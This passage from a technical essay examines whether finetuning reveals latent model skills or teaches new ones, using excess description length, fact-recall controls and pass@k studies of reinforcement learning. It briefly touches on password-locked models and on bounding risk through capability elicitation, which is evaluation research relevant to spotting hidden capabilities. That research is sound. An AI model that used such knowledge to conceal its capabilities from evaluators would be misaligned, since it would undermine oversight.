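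The rate comes from whole models, so it may not apply to 100 scattered parameters. Tan and colleagues also measured two bits per parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They treat their estimates as lower bounds because training was short and their measure excludes sequences the adapter has only partly learned.

Gains on held-out answers are stronger evidence that finetuning revealed knowledge when the answers are facts than when they depend on a procedure, because a model can learn a procedure during finetuning and apply it to new cases. For procedures, a comparison model that lacks the skill can help. If the 100 questions improve model A but not a similar model that never learned to decode, the questions alone were probably not enough to teach decoding. A similar model is hard to find, however. One with random weights lacks the skill but can't read English either, and a smaller model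 may learn more slowly. Unlearning leaves the model's size unchanged, but it may fail to remove the knowledge or may damage the parts that would learn the task.

Researchers can also train on one task and test on another, ideally with a training task that contains nothing the test task requires. For example, they could finetune Llama 3 on acronyms, which require the model to resist common words but not to count, and then test it on counting. A large gain would suggest that Llama 3 could already count and mainly had to stop relying on its prior. This would be more direct than comparing counting with multiplication, which may just be harder to learn. The prompt would have to fix the reply format in advance, or the gain might come from learning the format.

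Showing that a skill is missing is harder. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists ordinary reasons why finetuning might fail to bring out a skill the model has. The model may do better with strategies no person would use than by imitating human solutions. Finetuning may also need more examples than the researcher has, and it might not converge in models with deeply recurrent architectures.

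### Counting bits with excess description length

Donoway, who also led the study that trained random parameters, proposes counting bits of information instead of examples or parameters. The measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the ordinary training loss. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. Guessing among four options costs 2 bits, while giving the right one a probability of 87% costs 0.2 bits. The formula is

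EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 of them. The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is that model's loss on example i, with question xᵢ and answer yᵢ. L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the final model on new questions of the same kind. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before each update, record the loss on the examples about to be used.
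2. Add up these losses over the first pass through the training data.
3. Continue for as many passes as improve the model, then measure its average loss on the test questions.
4. Multiply that average by n and subtract it from the sum.

Donoway and colleagues explain the sum of the losses as the length of a message. Alice and Bob have the same questions and copies of the same starting model, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model gives higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way, so Bob ends up with the same finetuned model as Alice. Encoding each new answer would still take some bits even with the finished model, so the formula subtracts those bits. The rest is information from the training answers that helps the model with new questions.

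In an invented example, a model trains on 100 four-option questions, and its loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2 bits. In a fast run, the loss falls all at once after three examples. The losses add up to 3 × 2.0 + 97 × 0.2 = 25.4 bits, and subtracting the final loss for all 100 examples, 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits, leaves an EDL of 5.4 bits. In a slow run, the loss falls in a straight line over all 100 examples, so it averages about 1.1 bits and adds up to about 110 bits, which leaves an EDL of about 90 bits.

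Both runs reached the same test loss, but the slow run took about 17 times as much information from the answers. Model A should resemble the fast run and model B the slow one, because finetuning only has to select among the skills model A already has.

A shorter training set also separates the runs. If each run stops after ten questions, the fast model ends at 0.2 bits and the slow one at about 1.8.

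| Training questions | EDL, fast run | Per question | EDL, slow run | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 bits | 0.54 | about 1 bit | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 bits | 0.054 | about 90 bits | 0.9 |

With more questions, EDL per question falls in the fast run and rises in the slow one. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to tell elicitation from teaching. EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation, whereas in teaching it can rise while the model acquires the skill, then falls once further examples become redundant. The researcher therefore has to do several finetuning runs on training sets of different sizes, starting with very small ones.

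### What simple cases show about the measure

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, which they intend as illustrations and not as models of how a neural network learns.

**Random labels.** If the answers to the 100 questions are random, the loss is 2 bits per question during training and still 2 bits per new question afterwards, so EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. This assumes the model starts with no preference among the options and doesn't become overconfident. If it memorises the training answers and its loss on new questions rises to 3 bits, EDL is 200 − 300 = −100. A clearly negative EDL suggests overfitting.

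A model that starts with a bias can have a positive EDL even on random labels. If it gives YES a probability of 95%, its average loss on random, balanced yes/no labels is 2.2 bits. The loss falls to 1 bit once the model learns that both labels are equally common. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect when training Qwen2.5-0.5B on random tokens. In a run where they measured no stored sequences, the number of bits needed to encode a new random sequence still fell from 1,068 to about 840, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of the tokens. Finetuning on shuffled answers can thus show how many bits come from losing an initial bias or learning which answers are possible.

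A yes/no label carries at most one bit on average, but an unexpected label can carry more. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely and only one of them predicts YES for a given question, the learner gives YES a probability of 1/1,024. A YES label then carries 10 bits and rules out all but one rule. Donoway and colleagues say such a label can contribute at most one bit, which doesn't fit their own formula for the learner's probabilities.

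Elicitation involves choosing among a few kinds of reply that the model can already produce. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show which kind of reply the task requires.

**Many separate concepts.** Teaching often requires examples of many different things before a model can do the whole task. If each of K concepts is equally common and one example is enough to learn it, the expected EDL after n examples is about

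K · Δ · (1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K))

where Δ is the number of bits that knowing a concept saves on a question about it. A letter code can serve as an example. Each question shows one encoded letter, and the model has to name the original. An unfamiliar letter costs log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits and a familiar one costs nothing, so K is 26 and Δ is 4.7.

| Training questions | Total EDL | EDL per question |
|---|---|---|
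| 10 | 7 bits | 0.7 |
| 47 | 66 bits | 1.4 |
| 200 | 122 bits | 0.6 |

EDL per question is highest at about 1.8 questions per concept, or 47 questions here. But a model that knows the order of the alphabet and how to shift letters only needs to learn which of 26 shifts the code uses. One letter is enough to identify the shift, which takes 4.7 bits instead of 122. The same finetuning set can therefore teach one model a cipher and elicit it from another, and in this idealised case EDL distinguishes teaching from eliciting.

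A rule that saves 2 bits on 5% of questions reduces the average loss by only 0.1 bits. So if a prior makes a model answer only a few questions wrongly, EDL will be small whether finetuning revealed the right answers or taught them. Testing those questions separately avoids this problem.

A model can learn the form of a reply long before it learns the task. If the training replies all begin with "The answer is", learning that wording might add 6 bits to EDL in each of the first three examples and nothing afterwards. The total of 18 bits is 1.8 per example with ten examples and 0.18 with 100. This decline in EDL per example looks like elicitation, even if the model is still guessing among the four options. When a model learns the format first and a new skill later, EDL per example can fall and then rise.

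Donoway and colleagues recommend including only the answer tokens in the calculation, or setting the format beforehand with instructions or worked examples. Neither method removes a bias towards one answer, such as the preference for YES, because that bias affects the answer token itself. Shuffled labels are a better check for it.

### How the training method affects the result

EDL depends on how the researcher trains the model. If a lower learning rate makes the fast run take 30 questions instead of three, its EDL rises from 5.4 to 54 bits, although the model, the questions and the final score are the same. Large batches also raise EDL, because every question in a batch is scored before the model can learn from any of them. Zhang and colleagues used 16 sequences for each update. At that batch size, the fast run would have an EDL of at least 16 × 1.8 = 28.8 bits.

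Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence by arguing that some training methods extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same method throughout a comparison. Even then, the same learning rate may suit one model better than another. It would be fairer to tune the learning rate for each model and compare the lowest EDL at which each reaches the same test loss.

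EDL also varies with the order of the training examples. Its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the relative uncertainty is greatest in the small training sets that are most useful for detecting elicitation. Repeating those runs in several random orders would help.

The formula assumes that the training and test questions come from the same distribution, which an answer-held-out split deliberately prevents. Suppose the slow run ends with a loss of 0.2 bits on new questions with familiar answers and 1.0 bits on questions with held-out answers. The EDL is then about 90 bits using the familiar answers and about 10 using the held-out ones. Both are worth reporting because the gap indicates how much of the improvement depends on having seen the answers in training.

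A low EDL may mean either that a skill was latent or that it was easy to learn, since EDL directly measures how much the training data had to supply. Forming acronyms, for example, is so simple that a model able to read letters might learn it from scratch for very few bits. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve, not what the model understands or how the improvement came about.

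### Experiments that change what a model knows beforehand

To check whether EDL can tell the two apart, researchers need models whose earlier training they control. Donoway and colleagues preview a companion paper that does this. Its experiments cover arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained a model on multiplication in operator notation before measuring EDL on the target task. This earlier training changed the pattern on the target task from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Randomly permuting the labels brought EDL close to zero, so EDL did not simply reflect how long or hard the model trained.

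*Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is probably the companion paper, so its results should not count as independent confirmation. It adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following to the tasks, and reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching required orders of magnitude more information for comparable performance.

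That comparison would be circular if the researchers had called a task "elicitation" because it needed few bits. The multiplication experiment avoids this because the researchers changed what the model knew and then observed the effect on EDL. As with the password-locked models, the researchers knew in advance whether finetuning would reveal knowledge or add it.

It also has the same limitation. A model that has just learned multiplication in one notation may use it more readily than a skill it picked up from scattered examples in its original training. In a harder test, one group would teach a skill to half of a set of models and hide it with further training, and another group would try to identify those models from EDL alone.

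The preview also reports how many bits per trained parameter an adapter can absorb before it falls well behind full finetuning. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues call these capacity thresholds but leave the reason for them as an open question. A shortage of storage seems unlikely to explain the lower figure. An adapter with 1,000 parameters would reach 0.05 bits per parameter on a 50-bit task, but at two bits per parameter it could store 2,000 bits. Very small adapters may instead lack the right connections to the computation that has to change.

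For the counting errors in Llama 3, a researcher could finetune on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 rows. They would write the count as one token or a fixed group of tokens and calculate the loss only on those tokens. If the loss on new lengths dropped after a few rows and EDL per row fell from the start, that would be evidence of elicitation. If EDL per row first rose and accuracy improved only after hundreds of rows, Llama 3 was probably learning at least part of the task. A second set of runs with shuffled counts would show how many bits the model gains from learning how common each count is, such as that 23 is as common as 20.

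### Controls for facts

EDL is less useful for finding out whether finetuning added individual facts, because it measures only information that carries over to the test questions. A model can learn the birth years of 1,000 invented people without getting better at guessing those of others. Its loss on new people stays high, so EDL is close to zero, although the training added a lot of knowledge.

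A gain on facts absent from the training data is better evidence of recall, but it needs a control too. In *Learning vs. Learning to Recall*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) trained prompts made of vectors instead of words to extract facts from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. As a control, they also trained prompts on randomly initialized models. Such a model holds no facts, so whatever it gets right must come from patterns in the training examples. They found that the examples contained patterns that prompt training could exploit, such as many subjects sharing the same answer.

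The same problem can affect LoRA, and a control with a random network detects only part of it. This control can show that one answer is common in the training data, but a random network can't infer a person's nationality from a surname unless those data teach it the connection. A pretrained model may make that inference without having learned anything about the person, so invented names are a useful second control.

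How quickly a model learns a fact during finetuning can also indicate whether it already knew that fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how reliably a model could state them before finetuning. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and as it learned the unknown facts, it made more errors about facts it had known. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* later found a similar difference in speed, but its model still learned most of the facts it had shown no latent knowledge of.

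Learning speed is easier to interpret when the researcher compares facts with equally common answers. A model may learn that an unknown person was born in London faster than it learns that a known person was born in a small village whose name takes several tokens. London's higher prior probability then makes the unknown fact look like one the model already held. Adding invented people with the same two birthplaces would show how much of the speed comes from the answer alone.

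### Does reinforcement learning extend the base model?

The question is different for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from supplied solutions. Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised finetuning, so researchers have mostly relied on repeated sampling.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other tasks. They measured pass@k, the chance of getting at least one right answer in k attempts. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mostly make solutions the base model could already produce more likely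 and do not add new ones.

A small example shows how the ranking of a base model and its trained version can reverse as the number of attempts grows. If the base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, it can already reach both solutions. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

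Evidence about elicitation has to come from individual problems, because averages alone don't show that the base model could solve everything the trained model can. The base model could have the higher average at large k even if it never solved a problem that the trained model solved.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model given enough attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which favours the base model when many attempts are allowed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. They found that reinforcement learning could improve results on this measure at every number of attempts. The measure depends on a reliable judge of the reasoning, which is harder to obtain than a check of the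 final answer.

Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on a wider range of tasks. They report improvements on some tasks that the base model failed however many times they sampled it. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that sampling the base model doesn't recover in practice, but it doesn't settle whether the parts of those solutions were already latent in the base model.

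A base model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no solution. Reinforcement learning could start with five-step problems, which the model solves 3% of the time, and raise the success rate per step to 95%. The trained model would then solve the 20-step problem in 36% of attempts. Training would have made the model reliable enough to combine steps it could already perform, but the solution would count as new under the sampling test.

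The success of low-rank LoRA in Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments does not settle the dispute either, because a small update could make the model's existing steps more reliable or lead it to combine them in a new way.

A more direct test would be to give the base model the opening steps of a correct solution written by the trained model, adding one step at a time, and count how often the base model's sampled next step is valid. If it usually continued correctly, training probably made existing skills more reliable. If it almost always failed at the same step across many solutions, that step would be the best candidate for something the training added. The researcher would need to judge the samples by their content, since the base model might word the same step differently.
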